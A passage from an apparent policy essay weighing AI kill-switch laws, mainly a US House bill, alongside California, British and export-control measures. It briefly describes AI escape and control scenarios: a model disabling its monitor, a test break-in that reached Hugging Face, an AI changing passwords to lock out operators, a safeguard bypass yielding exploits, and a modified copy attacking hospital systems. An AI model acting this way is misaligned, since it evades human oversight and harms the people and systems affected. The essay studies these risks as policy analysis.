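Only the second requires any harm, so DHS could act on a warning sign, such as a model that disables its monitor. But the fourth is very broad. Read literally, it could include a warehouse robot that collects the wrong cart because it learned the wrong goal in training, if the model controlling it was large enough. The bill requires any action to be "proportionate", which should rule out a national shutdown in such a case, but DHS would judge what is proportionate.

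A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. It could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine comes to at most $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by stopping it than it would pay in fines. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which is probably the more serious threat for the largest developers.

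### An incident that the bill may not cover

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to other people.

DHS could reply that the testing exclusion applies only in a controlled environment, and that the models left that environment when they reached Hugging Face. One of the models was also already on sale. This reading is reasonable, but lawyers should not have to settle it during an emergency. The sponsors could instead state that an escape from a test counts as an incident, and extend the duty to models that a company uses only internally.

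### Where the American proposals stand

In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, which gives him more influence over the agenda of a House his party will control.

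The Senate has shown less urgency. In September it blocked an attempt by the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy to speed up a bill requiring kill switches, as Mark (2026) reports in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*. It did not reject the bill's contents. A few days earlier, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) had given Congress little chance of acting on AI before the midterm elections.

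Two other House bills deal with related duties. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in areas including outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text matching her outline. Lieu would accept a federal minimum standard only if states could go further.

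That dispute matters to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight on 18 September 2026. The order asks for recommendations and doesn't give any official the power to shut down a model. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four experts who will advise on the recommendations. The proposals under consideration include requiring developers to build an emergency shutoff and placing independent verifiers inside their companies. The order also calls on the federal government to regulate AI more strictly, according to *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026).

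Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revives parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. The federal bill has the same weakness, since a cheaper model could also be dangerous, but DHS could change the definition.

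### Britain's refusal

The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. *UK government rejects calls for an AI 'kill switch'* (Hale, 2026) mainly argues that a country with such a switch would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligent systems built in the United States. A British switch could stop servers in Britain but not a model running abroad.

This is a good reason not to rely on a national switch, but it only partly weakens the case for having one. Many incidents are local, and a government can still limit the damage if it can isolate a compromised data centre on its own territory.

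On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue this through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. His call gives no one the power to shut down a system, but it addresses the objection raised in September, because an international agreement could cover models that a British switch can't reach. The agreement would still need to specify who acts when a model running in one country causes harm in another.

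### A shutdown that has already happened

American officials have already caused a worldwide shutdown of two AI models without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

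Anthropic said the government had learned of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and getting the model to identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. Roll Call reports that the department lifted the controls later in June and that Anthropic then restored the models.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein sees this as a large power with no coherent rules about when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The case also shows that an order limited to some users can cut off all of them. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, American customers could have kept the service. Requiring narrower controls, like the account suspensions in Lieu and Moran's bill, could therefore make government orders less disruptive as well as easier to enforce.

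### Speed, mistakes and abuse

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off, and what justifies using it. This criticism applies less to Lieu and Moran's bill than to the export controls, because the bill specifies a decision-maker and a list of incidents. But much still depends on how DHS interprets the list.

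The argument for letting an official act without a judge's approval is that an agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour, while a court may need days to understand the evidence. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would fail. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company got any reply. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

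Unnecessary shutdowns would be common even if officials acted reasonably. Suppose a shutdown costs customers $50 million and would prevent $1 billion in harm if the danger is real. Ordering it is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 5%. An official who ordered a shutdown whenever the chance was 10% would be deciding well, but nine out of ten orders would prove unnecessary.

The bill has a stricter standard than this because the Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred. That protects companies from orders based on suspicion alone, but it could also delay an order when the evidence is strong but incomplete. A better way to limit the harm from mistakes would be for orders to lapse after a few days unless a judge extended them. DHS could then act quickly without getting an open-ended power. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and provides no compensation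 for companies or customers if the order proves wrong.

An official could also abuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help a competitor. The broad definition of loss of control makes this easier, because almost any capable model sometimes does something its developer didn't intend. Under the bill, the private information that companies submit would also be exempt from public records laws. There are good security reasons for this, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether an order was justified.

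Supporters reply that having no clear law is riskier. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process", and the June shutdown is good evidence that it needs a clear process. The bill would at least require a stated kind of incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said in a statement reported by Roll Call that no current law guarantees that the leading developers can shut down a system that malfunctions. In an August interview summarised in Congressman Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu added that advanced closed models were already breaking into other companies' systems.

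These replies make a strong case for requiring developers to keep a working shutdown capability, but a weaker one for letting a single political appointee decide when to use it. Congress could adopt the bill's requirement for developers and put stricter limits on the appointee's authority.

### Who checks that the system has stopped?

A developer has an incentive to report that it has complied, so the bill requires DHS to verify compliance through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic work. Inspectors can confirm that known servers have stopped, but they can't easily prove that no copy is running elsewhere.

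The bill requires a check only after a shutdown order. DHS would have the power to investigate earlier, but companies wouldn't have to practise a shutdown beforehand. The Washington Examiner piece opposing the bill imagines an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A shutdown control that relied on those passwords would fail when somebody used it. Regular drills with an outside observer could reveal this weakness. The independent verifiers under consideration in California could observe the drills, since they would already know the company's systems.

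### A modified copy on a customer's servers

The hardest case for these laws is a copy of a model that the developer doesn't control. In the Brown University example, a firm's adapted copy of a licensed model breaks into hospital computer systems from a rented data centre, and the firm could refuse to shut it down.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the firm is probably not a covered company, because it uses the model itself instead of offering it to others and earns far less than $500 million from it. The copy may count as a covered system because the original model cost more than $100 million to train, but the bill doesn't specify whether that cost carries over to a fine-tuned version. The company that owns the data centre only rents out the servers, so it probably isn't covered either.

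DHS could send an order to the original developer, which the bill covers. But the developer can't stop a program on somebody else's computers, and the bill only requires it to be able to stop its own technology. If the developer shut down its public service, millions of other customers would lose the model while the dangerous copy kept running. DHS could widen the definitions to include firms like this one, and the bill directs it to consider how developers make weights available. DHS would have to do this before the incident, because making a rule takes far longer than copying a model.

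If the firm instead fine-tunes the model through the developer's online service and the weights never leave the developer's servers, the developer can suspend the firm's account alone, and DHS can order it to. A law could encourage this arrangement, or require developers that hand over weights to keep a contractual right and a technical means to shut down the copy. Neither measure would help with stolen or openly published weights.

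The other proposals don't solve the problem. SB 1047 limited a full shutdown to models and modified versions that the developer controlled, so reviving its wording would still leave out those the developer doesn't control. In Europe, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its maker's legal duties, which puts responsibility on the party that can act. But security work is not generally a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 15 might not apply to the firm.

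If the modified copy controlled a warehouse robot instead, European law would give better protection. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine in a way that affects its safety becomes responsible for it as its manufacturer. The robot would still need an emergency stop, which a worker could press without finding out who trained the model or asking a government for an order.
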